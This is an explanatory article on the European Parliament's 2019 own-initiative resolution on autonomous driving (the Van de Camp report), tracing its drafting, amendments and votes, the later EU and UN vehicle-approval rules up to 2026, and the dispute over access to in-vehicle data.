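# The European Parliament's 2019 resolution on autonomous driving in European transport (the Van de Camp report)

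## The Commission's strategy and how Parliament answered it

The resolution on autonomous driving in European transport is a political statement by the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union. Parliament adopted it on 15 January 2019 by 585 votes to 85, with 26 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Autonomous driving in European transport* (2019). The resolution is also called the Van de Camp report, after Wim van de Camp, the Dutch Christian Democrat who drafted it in the Committee on Transport and Tourism. It responded to *On the road to automated mobility* (2018), a strategy paper (a "communication", in EU terms) that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 17 May 2018.

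Parliament answered the Commission's strategy with an own-initiative resolution, which was not legally binding. In ordinary EU lawmaking, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament amends and adopts it together with the Council, where the national governments sit. An own-initiative report starts without such a proposal. A committee chooses a subject and names one member, the rapporteur, to draft the report and steer it to a vote. If the full chamber, or plenary, then approves the committee's text, it becomes a resolution. Members can use a resolution to criticise the Commission and make requests of it, but not to change a law or force the Commission to propose one. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its part-session* (2019) lists the text among that week's 23 non-legislative acts and invites the governments to take note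 of it.

The resolution still had some weight because of its timing. Along with the strategy, the Commission had proposed a complete revision of the General Safety Regulation, the EU law on the safety equipment of new vehicles. Parliament had a binding vote on that proposal, and the negotiations were still open when members debated Van de Camp's text.

### What the Commission planned

The Commission wanted Europe to lead the world in putting connected and automated vehicles on the road. It hoped they would reduce deaths, congestion and emissions, and help the EU reach "Vision Zero", the goal of no road deaths by 2050. It also had an industrial motive, citing forecasts that by 2025 revenues could exceed EUR 620 billion for the EU car industry and EUR 180 billion for the EU electronics sector.

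The safety case relied on an estimate that human error plays a role in 94 per cent of accidents. The estimate does not show that automation would prevent that share of accidents, because a computer might not have avoided every accident in which somebody made a mistake, and computers make mistakes of their own. The Commission did mention recent accidents in the United States and the danger that people would rely too much on the technology.

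To describe how far a vehicle can drive itself, it used the scale of SAE International, an engineering body once called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The levels run from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0, no automation.** The driver does everything, as in an older car that offers no more help than a warning light.
- **Level 1, assistance.** The system either steers or controls the speed. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front is the familiar case.
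- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system steers and controls the speed in certain situations, for instance holding the lane and the distance on a motorway, while the driver keeps watching the road.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The driver may look away, but has to take over when the system asks. Think of a car that crawls through a motorway jam by itself while the driver answers messages.
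- **Level 4, high automation.** Within a defined setting the system copes with every situation alone, like a driverless shuttle on a fixed route between a station and an office park.
- **Level 5, full automation.** The system handles the whole journey, wherever it leads. A taxi without a steering wheel that could take any passenger to any address would qualify.

Vehicles with level 1 and 2 automation were already on sale in 2018, and the Commission expected the higher levels between 2020 and 2030. It grouped levels 3 and 4 together as vehicles that can drive themselves in a limited number of situations. Parliament later counted level 3 as driver assistance instead, amid doubts about whether an inattentive driver can take back control in time.

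The Commission's dates for particular uses look bold. It expected that by 2020 cars and trucks could handle some motorway driving alone, and rubbish trucks and self-parking cars could manage certain slow manoeuvres in cities. It also expected small urban shuttles by then, though most likely with human supervision or on very short routes. All new cars would have an internet connection by 2022. Vehicles that drive themselves under specific conditions could become "commonplace by 2030" if lawmakers had the rules ready.

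Most of the planned measures were preparatory, and many were due within months:

| Planned measure | Date given in May 2018 |
|---|---|
| Rules on data recorders, protection against cyber-attacks and platooning (trucks that follow each other closely under electronic control) | Proposed the same day, in the revision of the General Safety Regulation |
| Guidelines for national safety assessments of automated vehicles | 2018 |
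| A single EU platform to coordinate tests on open roads | 2018 |
| A recommendation on data sharing, cybersecurity and radio spectrum for 5G tests | 2018 |
| A regulation on secure messages between vehicles and roadside equipment | End of 2018 |
| Free high-accuracy positioning from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system | 2019 |
| A research partnership with a long-term plan | Next long-term EU budget |
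| A forum on ethical questions | None |

The plan came with funding. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020, had set aside about EUR 300 million for automated vehicles, and calls for proposals worth EUR 103 million were to follow between 2018 and 2020. The Commission offered up to another EUR 450 million from its infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, for digital transport projects that support automation.

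The Commission also admitted that it could not foresee the long-term effects. If travel became cheaper and drivers were free to do other things, people might travel more and further, which could increase total traffic and emissions. This possibility is hard to reconcile with the promise of less congestion a few pages earlier, and the only remedy the Commission proposed was more research.

### From 32 paragraphs to 82

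Van de Camp's draft of 20 July 2018 had 32 paragraphs. Members tabled 340 amendments across all the committees involved, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files. Of these, 184 were tabled in the transport committee, and Van de Camp wrote 26 of those himself, as Parltrack's *Activities of Wim van de CAMP related to 2018/2089(INI)* shows.

Half of Van de Camp's 26 amendments dealt with ships, trains, aircraft or the list of transport modes. He added paragraphs on automated ports, digital railway signalling and smart shipping, and the final text kept their substance. In July he had written that highly automated vehicles would be on sale by 2030; in September he replaced the year with "in the upcoming years". He also proposed to stress that fully autonomous vehicles can work without a connection. The Commission had already accepted this, but it expected connectivity to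 be a major enabler in the medium term and planned to pursue automation and connectivity together. Parliament kept Van de Camp's point in its preamble and also asked for more support for the systems that let vehicles exchange messages with each other and with road infrastructure.

Three other committees sent opinions, which are suggestions that the committee in charge may copy, change or ignore. The European Parliament's *Report on autonomous driving in European transport* (2018) reproduces all three, along with the committee votes. The plenary vote completes the list:

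| Stage | Rapporteur | Date | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal affairs, opinion | Emil Radev | 10 October 2018 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal market and consumer protection, opinion | Arndt Kohn | 11 October 2018 | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Industry, research and energy, opinion | Hans-Olaf Henkel | 5 November 2018 | 46 | 1 | 4 |
| Transport, report | Wim van de Camp | 22 November 2018 | 33 | 3 | 0 |
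| Plenary, resolution | Wim van de Camp | 15 January 2019 | 585 | 85 | 26 |

The transport committee drew most heavily on the legal affairs committee's opinion, copying eight of its eleven paragraphs almost word for word. Most of these concern who pays after a crash. It also took two paragraphs from the internal market committee, including a demand that lawmakers settle the ethical questions before self-driving vehicles enter traffic. The industry committee supplied several passages of the preamble and a paragraph on how automated vehicles will change the distribution of goods, but the resolution omits its proposal for national observatories to monitor automated mobility. A fourth committee, employment, delivered no opinion, and Parltrack lists no rapporteur for it.

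This copying explains much of the growth and why the text reads unevenly. For example, two separate passages on public distrust of automated driving both call for investment in extensive research on artificial intelligence.

Only Jacqueline Foster, Peter Lundgren and Marie-Christine Arnautu voted against the report in the transport committee on 22 November. The main dispute had been over rival compromises on vehicle data. Tripoteau's article for the news service Agence Europe, *MEPs call on Commission to present a data access strategy*, described the winning version as the one more favourable to car manufacturers.

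The plenary then appears to have changed nothing. Shortly before the vote, Agence Europe's *Autonomous cars; European Parliament proposes initial approach to liability issues* said members were expected to adopt the text as it stood. Parltrack lists a single vote on the whole report, with no separate votes on amendments. The version in the EU's Official Journal (in Polish, the European Parliament's *Jazda autonomiczna w transporcie europejskim*, 2019) has the same 82 paragraphs in the same order as the committee's text.

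### Aircraft, ships and trains

Parliament welcomed the communication and agreed with most of its aims. Its main complaint was that the Commission had written almost entirely about roads. In paragraph 11 of the resolution, members objected that the strategy lacked analysis and proposals for autonomous vehicles in all modes of transport, and asked for a separate analysis and strategy for each mode. In paragraph 12, they asked the Commission and the national governments to widen their policies to include collective transport. They wanted the Council's high-level meetings on autonomous driving, whose work they praised in paragraph 13, to do the same.

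The complaint was fair about ships and trains. It was less fair about collective transport, since the Commission had named urban shuttles among the uses it expected by 2020. It was partly fair about aviation, where the EU had adopted new safety rules in 2018 that Parliament itself praised and that included a legal basis for regulating all civil drones.

Members backed the complaint with detail. The final text has 20 paragraphs under the road transport heading and 20 on the other modes combined.

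For aircraft, Parliament mainly asked for detailed rules without delay. Members argued that a single approach for all drones would not let automated aircraft fly safely alongside crewed ones, and that the rules should reflect the risk of each operation and the area below it.

Parliament asked the Commission to define levels of automation for sea and inland shipping, much as SAE had done for cars, and to set common standards that would also cover ports. It saw the most promise in inland waterways and short sea routes, but wanted ships' bridges to stay staffed because ships close to one another need to communicate.

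Parliament's main request on railways was for common protocols and standards for autonomous trains and light rail, written in consultation with the industry. Members also wanted the Commission to speed up the European Train Control System, a shared signalling and control system that automatic train operation can build on.

### Research and the Joint Undertaking

Parliament recalled the EUR 300 million in research funding from Horizon 2020 and recommended that the EU continue these programmes under its successor, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), and extend them to every mode of transport. It did not name a new sum. It also wanted research on subjects including the long-term effects of autonomous transport on consumers, social mobility and accident numbers.

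In paragraph 77, the European Parliament called on the Commission to establish a Joint Undertaking for autonomous transport, modelled on Shift2Rail for railways and Clean Sky for aeronautics. A Joint Undertaking is a body under EU law in which the Commission and industry jointly fund and run a research programme. Parliament wanted industry to lead the initiative and wanted it to make commercial sense. It also expected the initiative to develop compatible technology across the EU.

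The Commission had been less specific in May 2018, when it promised only a "partnership" under the next long-term budget. By January 2019 it had moved closer to Parliament's position, as its reply in the plenary showed.

### The debate of January 2019

The plenary considered the report on the evening before the vote as a "short presentation", in which the rapporteur speaks, a few members comment and a commissioner replies. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Autonominis vairavimas Europos transporte* (2019), has a Lithuanian title but keeps each speech in its original language.

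Van de Camp began by presenting self-driving vehicles of every kind, including metros and inland barges, as a matter of European industrial policy. He expected them to benefit other sectors, as space research had, and said that the United States, China, South Korea and even Israel were working on them as fast as they could. He attributed 90 per cent of accidents to human failure and said that road safety led directly to the question of liability. He also wondered whether Europeans were ready to trust themselves to a fully self-driving car. His main request was for a single set of European rules, so that cars, boats and trains could cross borders without trouble. Finally, he asked the next Commission, due to take office after that year's elections, to include a proper chapter on the subject in its programme.

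His public statements the next day emphasized international competition more. "China and the USA are not waiting," he said in Parliament's press release, which the car suppliers' association CLEPA reposted as *MEPs call for safety and liability rules for driverless cars*. In *Autonomous driving* (2019), a statement from his own political group, the EPP Group, he said that the relevant legislation in the United States was blocked and that Europe must seize the opportunity. Both remarks can be true, since American companies were testing cars while Congress had yet to pass a federal law, but they suggest different remedies. Europe needs research money if its rivals are ahead in technology, but it can gain by writing rules first if they are stuck on legislation.

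Morten Messerschmidt, a Danish member, voted for the resolution but complained in his explanation of vote that Parliament was rushing to regulate cars whose hardware and software nobody yet knew. He wanted lawmakers to ease off a little. John Howarth of the British Labour Party asked whether people would still be free to drive their own cars wherever they liked, a question he thought politicians would have to answer sooner or later. Both speeches are in the European Parliament's *Autonoom rijden in het Europees vervoer* (2019), the record of the explanations of vote.

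The clearest disagreement was about jobs, between two members of the same group, the European Conservatives and Reformists. Notis Marias, a Greek member, accepted that autonomous driving would come, but warned in Parliament's debate of serious social losses, above all in employment. He wanted support for people who might lose their work, and progress that was safe and socially fair. Daniel Hannan, a British Conservative, in effect replied the next day. He guessed that driving was the largest single employer of men and agreed that many of those jobs would go, but argued that the drivers would not necessarily stay unemployed. He asked where all the unemployed former video-rental workers and travel agents were. He said that technology had always changed how people work, and that more people had jobs in most countries than ever before.

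So Hannan and Marias did not differ much about the losses. Hannan was talking about total employment over time and Marias about particular drivers, and a labour market can recover even if a lorry driver of 55 never earns the same wage again. In a footnote, the European Commission had cited a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, which estimated that demand for drivers in Europe could fall from 3.2 million to 1 million by 2030. A drop that steep would leave little time for the gradual adjustment Hannan had in mind. The Commission thought a slow transition more likely, in which drivers would stay in the cab and do other work on the motorway, and it noted that Europe was short of drivers anyway.

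The same study proposed that fleet operators pay for temporary permits to run driverless trucks, which would let governments control the pace of adoption and raise money for retraining. Parliament did not take up this proposal. In the resolution, members acknowledged that automation might cost jobs in transport and harm the insurance sector, asked for initiatives to map the changes in employment, and recommended courses and training. The industry committee had wanted a "just transition" for the workers affected, with support while they changed jobs. The adopted text has "smooth transition" instead and names no fund to pay for it.

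Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, answered for the Commission on 14 January and accepted the broad direction of the report. According to the European Parliament's record, she singled out a single platform to bring together everyone in the field, a joint undertaking to combine public and private efforts, and the revision of the vehicle safety rules. Members had asked for the joint undertaking in paragraph 77, and she noted their support for it.

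She also listed data access, liability, ethics and skills as issues to tackle, but did not promise a law on any of them. She spoke of passengers switching easily between modes of transport, but made no commitment on automated aircraft, ships or trains, which were the subject of Parliament's main complaint. The Commission also sent a formal written response to the resolution, listed on Parltrack as SP(2019)355.

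Jourová pressed hardest on the vehicle safety rules, where Parliament's vote would have legal force. She told members "We really have no time to waste" and urged them to finish the legal text before their term ended that spring.

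## Vehicle safety, approval and testing

Like Jourová, members wanted quick action on the vehicle safety rules because too many people were still dying on the roads. In the preamble of its report, the European Parliament put the EU's 2016 road toll at more than 25,000 deaths and 135,000 serious injuries. Members noted that progress towards the Commission's goal of halving annual road deaths between 2010 and 2020 seemed to have stagnated.

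MEPs expected automation to improve road safety because "the overwhelming majority of road accidents are due to human error". Van de Camp made the same claim in his July draft, the European Parliament's *Projet de rapport sur les véhicules autonomes dans les transports européens* (2018), and it remained in the text at every later stage. Karoline Graswander-Hainz, an Austrian Social Democrat, tried to weaken it in amendments 5 and 6, which Parltrack lists in *22 Amendments of Karoline GRASWANDER-HAINZ related to 2018/2089(INI)*. She proposed saying only that human behaviour, or human error, contributes to a majority of crashes.

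Her wording implies a smaller benefit from automation. If a driver glances at the radio on an unlit street and hits a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, the driver has made a mistake, but an attentive driver might have hit the pedestrian too. "Due to" implies that replacing the driver would have prevented the crash, while "contributes" leaves that open. As an invented example, if people made mistakes in 90 of 100 crashes, but only 50 of the crashes would not have happened without the mistake, a flawless computer would prevent 50. A computer that also caused ten new crashes would prevent a net 40.

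In amendment 5 she also specified that the crashes involved non-automated vehicles. When people do all the driving, they make nearly all the driving mistakes, so the statistic is weak evidence of how well a computer would drive on the same roads.

The transport committee kept the strongest wording, that human error is "estimated to play a decisive role in the majority" of accidents, although the industry committee had offered a softer version. Members drew a more cautious conclusion from this premise. They wanted the law to require advanced safety systems, such as automatic emergency brakes and lane departure warnings, which they considered proven.

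Members also disagreed about how safe an automated vehicle should be before it goes on sale. Graswander-Hainz wanted manufacturers to demonstrate a high level of safety first. A member of the internal market committee argued, in an amendment reproduced by Parltrack, that excessive standards could lead to more deaths by delaying vehicles that were already much safer than human drivers. In 2018, however, too few automated cars were on the road to establish the safety record that would make this a good argument. The resolution calls in general terms for stringent safety requirements.

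### How a new model gets approved

A manufacturer needs type-approval before it can sell a new model across the EU. The normal procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU country and sends it a technical description of the model.
2. A testing organisation working for that authority checks sample vehicles and parts against a long list of EU and UN rules, on everything from brakes to noise.
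3. The authority checks that the factory can build every vehicle to the same standard.
4. If the model passes, the authority grants the approval, and all other EU countries have to accept it.
5. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with each vehicle, which lets the buyer register it anywhere in the EU.

In 2018 the list had no entry for a car that drives itself, and some rules, such as those on steering, assumed a human driver. A manufacturer could ask for an exemption for new technology. It had to explain why the vehicle could not meet the existing rules and show with test results that the vehicle was at least as safe as one that did. The national authority could then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, while the Commission and a committee of national representatives decided whether to authorise the vehicle for the whole EU. If they refused, the manufacturer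 lost the provisional approval.

The industry committee called this route "insufficient" because it created "an excessive investment risk". A company could spend years developing a car and gain one national authority's approval, only to be refused at EU level. The committee therefore asked the Commission to start work on EU type-approval legislation for automated vehicles, in line with the rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It also asked for better market surveillance, meaning checks on vehicles after they have gone on sale. It wanted these checks to be standardised and transparent, and to include cross-border tests on open roads and periodic inspections.

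The transport committee copied the request for market surveillance into paragraph 29 but dropped the request for a type-approval law. Similarly, an amendment called for a clear European legal framework on automated vehicles and the prompt launch of the remaining Galileo satellites, but the resolution kept only the request for the satellites. Elsewhere, members called for "appropriate regulatory frameworks" without specifying any.

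Parliament relied on rules that were already in preparation. It wanted road safety legislation at UN, EU and national level to be ready for automated driving as soon as possible (paragraph 25), and it asked for an "ambitious" General Safety Regulation (paragraph 26). It also urged the Commission and national governments to agree on a common position and lead the technical work at WP.29, the UNECE forum that writes international vehicle rules (paragraph 28). There was a good case for international rules because carmakers sell worldwide. But the industry committee had asked for an EU law that followed the UN's work, and Parliament could have supported both.

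### The approval law that followed

Parliament and the Council did what the industry committee had asked in November 2019, when they adopted the General Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. Article 11 lists what automated vehicles need, including systems that replace the driver's control and monitor the surroundings, and requires the Commission to write the technical rules.

In August 2022, the Commission set approval rules for driverless vehicles in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The rules covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a defined area, driving between fixed points such as two freight depots, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The Commission explained in the recitals that the assessment relies heavily on the traffic scenarios relevant to each use, and that the list of uses should be reviewed regularly.

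Under these rules, manufacturers could get driverless vehicles approved only as a "small series" of at most 1,500 registrations per type a year across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A robotaxi company no longer needed an exemption, but part of the investment risk remained because it could not expand quickly with one model, however well that model drove.

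In March 2026 the Commission began to lift the limit, starting with valet parking. It judged that the technology was ready for mass production and that UN steering and braking rules now covered cars that can switch between a human driver and a computer. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers check whether the car stops for an object the size of the smallest road user it can detect, placed behind a bend, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added valet parking to the approval list for unlimited production, with effect from June.

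The EU had already adopted rules on market surveillance before the resolution. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each country to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's WP.29 adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that a system drives at least as safely as a competent human, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. This settles, at least on paper, how safe these systems must be, a question that had divided members in 2018, but much will depend on how authorities measure a "competent" driver.

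WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls. In 2018, by contrast, the industry committee called it essential that autonomous vehicles always have a central human override, but the transport committee left that demand out.

The new rules were not yet in force in the EU in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave their expected start as roughly a month away, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered Regulation 185, only on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)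 but called them the beginning of a framework that will need continued refinement.

The EU, the United States, China and Japan all supported them. That meets Parliament's wish for international harmonisation, though it does not show that the EU led the work. A pending proposal, the European Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*, would align EU type-approval still more closely with international standards.

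### Level 3 and the inattentive driver

In paragraph 34, members worried that drivers of level 3 cars would become complacent and asked for studies on how the car should signal that it needs help and what happens if the driver reacts late. Three nearly identical amendments would have added driver training and assessment, but the final text omits both.

Members also asked lawmakers to distinguish more clearly between vehicles with driver assistance, including those at level 3, and automated vehicles, at levels 4 and 5. According to Parltrack, Van de Camp added this grouping himself in amendment 98. SAE counts level 3 as automated driving because the system does all the driving while it is switched on. The resolution is also inconsistent, since its preamble lists level 3 with the higher levels, at which "a vehicle becomes self-driving".

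Van de Camp's grouping makes some sense, since a level 3 car still needs a qualified driver on board, but it obscures why level 3 is difficult. With driver assistance, the driver should be watching the road all the time. A level 3 driver may have been reading for twenty minutes and then has to look up, work out where the other cars are and decide what to do, perhaps within seconds.

EU law did not adopt the grouping. Regulation 2019/2144 defines an "automated vehicle" as one that can drive for certain periods without continuous supervision but may still need the driver to intervene, which describes level 3. It defines a vehicle that needs no supervision as "fully automated".

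The UN dealt with the handover in Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in June 2020. It first allowed level 3 driving at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and responsive. When it asks the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. In 2022 WP.29 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Stopping is fairly safe in a slow traffic jam but riskier in fast traffic.

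Complacency has also become a problem at level 2, where the car can steer for long stretches while the driver remains responsible. The European Commission added such systems, along with valet parking, to the list for unlimited production. The fiercest dispute concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee in Brussels could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads after a single national approval. In June, Vimal (2026) reported in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* that Sweden's transport authority wanted the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits.

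In 2018, the exemption route required one national approval followed by a committee decision. Parliament's industry committee had feared that the route would deter companies. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that it could open the whole EU to a new system too easily.

### Event data recorders

An event data recorder stores a vehicle's data from just before, during and after a crash. In paragraph 30, members wanted a law to make recorders compulsory, to improve accident investigations and help establish who was responsible. Van de Camp's draft had linked the recorders to the rules on eCall, the system that automatically calls the emergency services, but in September he referred to the General Safety Regulation instead.

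Graswander-Hainz wanted the rules on recorders to be regularly reviewed and harmonised, and the final text calls for this too. It leaves out her proposal to harmonise how recorders sample and store data and who can read it, so it is less specific about access. It also covers more vehicles, because she had asked for recorders only in highly automated ones.

Regulation 2019/2144 adopted the broad requirement Parliament wanted, making event data recorders compulsory in new models of cars and vans from July 2022 and in all new cars and vans from July 2024, with later dates for lorries and buses. The recorders store data such as speed and braking anonymously for accident research, which limits their use in determining who was at fault.

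An ordinary recorder can show that a car braked, but not necessarily whether a person or a computer was driving. One amendment therefore mentioned the UN's work on a separate data store for automated driving, but the resolution does not. UN Regulation 157 requires such a store in level 3 cars, to log when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over. The 2026 rules also require one, according to UN News.

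### Test areas in every country

Members expected automated and ordinary vehicles to share the roads for years, so in paragraph 41 they asked for more on-site tests of this mixed traffic. In paragraph 78 they urged every member state to designate, by 2020, urban and rural areas where research vehicles could drive in real traffic, and Van de Camp added a request for test frameworks that work across borders. Graswander-Hainz had wanted strict regulation of tests on public roads to protect people inside and outside the vehicle, but the final text asks only for "safeguarding road safety" in the test areas.

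The EU never turned the 2020 deadline into a legal duty. Countries went ahead separately, and a company that wanted to test across a border still needed two sets of permits. Type-approval does not solve this, because national traffic law decides where a vehicle may operate without a driver.

In June 2026, 18 of the 27 member states signed a declaration of intent on large cross-border test beds, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). The logistics news site trans.info reported that the signatories want to align their approval and permit procedures for freight and public transport, and that the EU has set aside EUR 20 million in 2026 for the digital infrastructure. The Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as "large-scale commercial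 pre-deployment", which goes beyond the research vehicles Parliament had in mind. However, the declaration does not create a right to drive autonomous vehicles across a border.

Later that month the Commission also launched the *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026), a programme to bring automated driving to cities. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, announced it. She had voted for Van de Camp's report in the transport committee in November 2018.

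### Ethics before market entry

Parliament asked the Commission for ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence (paragraph 35) and for responsibility criteria and safeguards to protect people (paragraph 36). It also insisted that lawmakers resolve the ethical questions before self-driving vehicles become available in traffic, and that each vehicle undergo a prior assessment (paragraph 37).

The last demand came from the internal market committee. One member illustrated it by asking whether a car should always avoid a child who runs into the road, even if that means crashing deliberately and harming its own driver. This dilemma is a poor test for approving cars, because a car rarely knows for certain who will be hurt. Many ordinary driving choices also have an ethical side, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

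*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an expert group appointed by the Commission, made 20 non-binding recommendations. The experts advised manufacturers to consider how a vehicle constantly distributes risk among road users, and did not try to prescribe the right answer to every dilemma.

Some of these ideas became law in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. When a driverless system faces an unavoidable risk to human life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age, or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside. In the case of the child in the road, the manufacturer therefore cannot design the car to always protect its occupants first, but still decides how it should manoeuvre.

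The EU has no separate ethical assessment for each vehicle model, and the AI Act of 2024 did not create one. The Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these do not apply directly to vehicles that need type-approval. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI in safety components. This avoids overlapping approval procedures, and it means that any ethical check depends on what the Commission includes in those rules.

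### What is on the road in late 2026

Members expected the roll-out of autonomous vehicles "already in 2020", and Van de Camp wrote in his explanatory statement that cars beyond "the current level 3" would arrive from that year. Both predictions were far too early. Germany approved the first level 3 car under UN Regulation 157, a Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021, and driverless passenger services in the EU are still local.

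The approval rules in December 2026 give a fair picture of how far automation has come:

| What the vehicle does | Who watches the road | What a manufacturer can sell in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls its speed with supervision | The driver | Unlimited numbers |
| Drives itself on motorways and similar roads, up to 130 km/h | The system, until it asks the driver to take over | Unlimited numbers |
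| Parks itself, up to 30 km/h | The system | Unlimited numbers |
| Carries people or goods without a driver in a defined area or on a fixed route | The system | Up to 1,500 registrations per type a year |

Van de Camp was wise to drop the year 2030 from his own forecast. In the preamble, members expected automation levels 3 to 5 to become available between 2020 and 2030, a forecast that could still prove right for level 4. Nothing on the EU's approval list comes close to level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere.

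Road deaths have fallen slowly in the meantime. The EU missed its target for 2020 even though the pandemic kept many people at home, with deaths 36 per cent lower than in 2010. In 2024 about 19,900 people died on the roads of the 27 member states. That is roughly a sixth fewer than in 2016, the year Parliament cited, excluding the United Kingdom, which was still a member then. Driverless vehicles are too rare to explain the decline.

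## Access to the data that vehicles produce

Cars constantly record their speed, location, faults and use, and many companies besides the manufacturer want those records. CLEPA, which represents car suppliers, estimated in *Access to in vehicle data* (2022) that a modern vehicle produces around 25 gigabytes an hour, and expected autonomous cars to produce terabytes.

Companies care about access to vehicle data because it can help them win repair work. Suppose a sensor detects that a brake pad is nearly worn out. The car sends this reading to the manufacturer over its built-in mobile connection, and the manufacturer displays a dashboard message offering an appointment at the nearest authorised dealer and quoting a price. The driver's usual independent garage doesn't receive the reading. It might have done the job for less, but the dealer has already replaced the pads by the time the driver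 comes in for the annual service.

The garage has no data about the brake and can't reach the driver through the car's screen. People in the debate call the second problem a lack of access to the car's "functions and resources". In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission acknowledged that manufacturers and digital platforms had privileged access to both the data and these functions and resources.

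Like garages, insurers and leasing companies are interested in the data. An insurer could use mileage and braking data to set premiums, and a leasing company could spot faults across its fleet. Reuters' *EU plans law to give car services groups access to vehicle data* (2025) described a dispute between such firms, Big Tech and carmakers over who earns money from the data. According to Leasing Life, the Commission estimates that the worldwide market for connected car services could be worth EUR 400 billion by 2030.

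### Through the server or in the car

Carmakers prefer to share data through their own servers, an arrangement they call the "extended vehicle". The car sends its data to the manufacturer. A garage signs a contract with the manufacturer, the driver consents, and the garage collects the data over the internet, usually for a fee. Copenhagen Economics' *A study on the market for in vehicle data* (2024) also covers a variant called the "neutral server", in which a separate company passes the data on so that the manufacturer need not see which garage is asking about which car.

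The argument for using the manufacturer's server is security. Outsiders never connect to the car itself, so a criminal who breaks into a garage's account may steal data but can't reach the brakes. The objection is that the manufacturer competes with the firms it supplies and can decide which data to release, how quickly and at what price. The Commission shared this concern in 2018, when it cited TRL's *Access to In-vehicle Data and Resources* (2017), a study it had ordered, and wrote that the use of manufacturers' servers "might in itself not be sufficient to ensure fair and undistorted competition".

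The alternative is direct access on board. Garages already have a simple form of this when they plug a tester into the diagnostic port. A more ambitious form is an application platform that runs approved software from other companies inside the car, much as a phone runs apps. Through its app, a garage could then learn of the worn pad as soon as the manufacturer does and make its own offer on the dashboard. But every extra app gives attackers another possible way in, and a software flaw in a moving car can kill somebody.

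Supporters of direct access think this risk is manageable. *Empowering the European automotive ecosystem*, from the motoring clubs' body FIA Region I, proposes building on manufacturers' existing security. Geotab's *Are connected car regulations up to date?* suggests a shared server run by a neutral party for now and an on-board platform later, with security certificates for independent firms. Geotab sells vehicle-tracking services, so it would benefit from both arrangements.

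The security argument is much stronger against letting outsiders send commands to a car than against letting them read how worn its brakes are. The server's delay also hardly matters for many services. A garage can wait ten minutes for brake-wear data, provided the dealer doesn't get it sooner. But server access alone doesn't let the garage show information on the car's dashboard.

### From "legislative actions" to "a strategy"

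In March 2018, in a resolution on vehicles that exchange messages with each other and with the road, Parliament had already asked the Commission for a law on access to in-vehicle data. Van de Camp's July draft followed that line and urged "legislative actions". The transport committee then had stronger versions in front of it, which Parltrack reproduces, and adopted weaker ones:

| Wording in the draft or amendments | Adopted wording | What members gave up |
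|---|---|---|
| The Commission should present "legislative actions" (draft) | It should present "a strategy" (paragraph 7) | The request for a law |
| The Commission's coming recommendations are a chance to set out "a roadmap" to legislation (amendments 47 and 48) | The recommendations present "opportunities" (paragraph 7) | Any link between the recommendations and a later law |
| There is a "need for" legislative actions (amendments 49 to 51) | There is a "need to explore" them (paragraph 8) | The view that a law was necessary |
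| Access should be "unrestricted" (amendments 49 to 51) | Access should be "secure" (paragraph 8) | A safeguard against conditions that manufacturers add |
| Access is for "the entire automotive value chain" (amendments 49 to 51) | Access is for "some third party entities" (paragraph 8) | A promise to any particular kind of firm |

The last change may have weakened the text the most, because paragraph 8 doesn't name the "third party entities". The Commission could have given access to insurers but not garages, or to garages but not insurers, and still have done what Parliament asked. Members did keep the demand for "real-time" access. They also kept paragraph 7's reference to the March 2018 resolution, although Parliament had asked for more in that resolution.

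Graswander-Hainz wrote amendments 48 and 50. Tripoteau reported that her Social Democratic group and the left-wing GUE/NGL supported a compromise calling for legislation, while the EPP and the liberal ALDE supported the strategy. The EPP therefore backed a weaker text than its own rapporteur had drafted.

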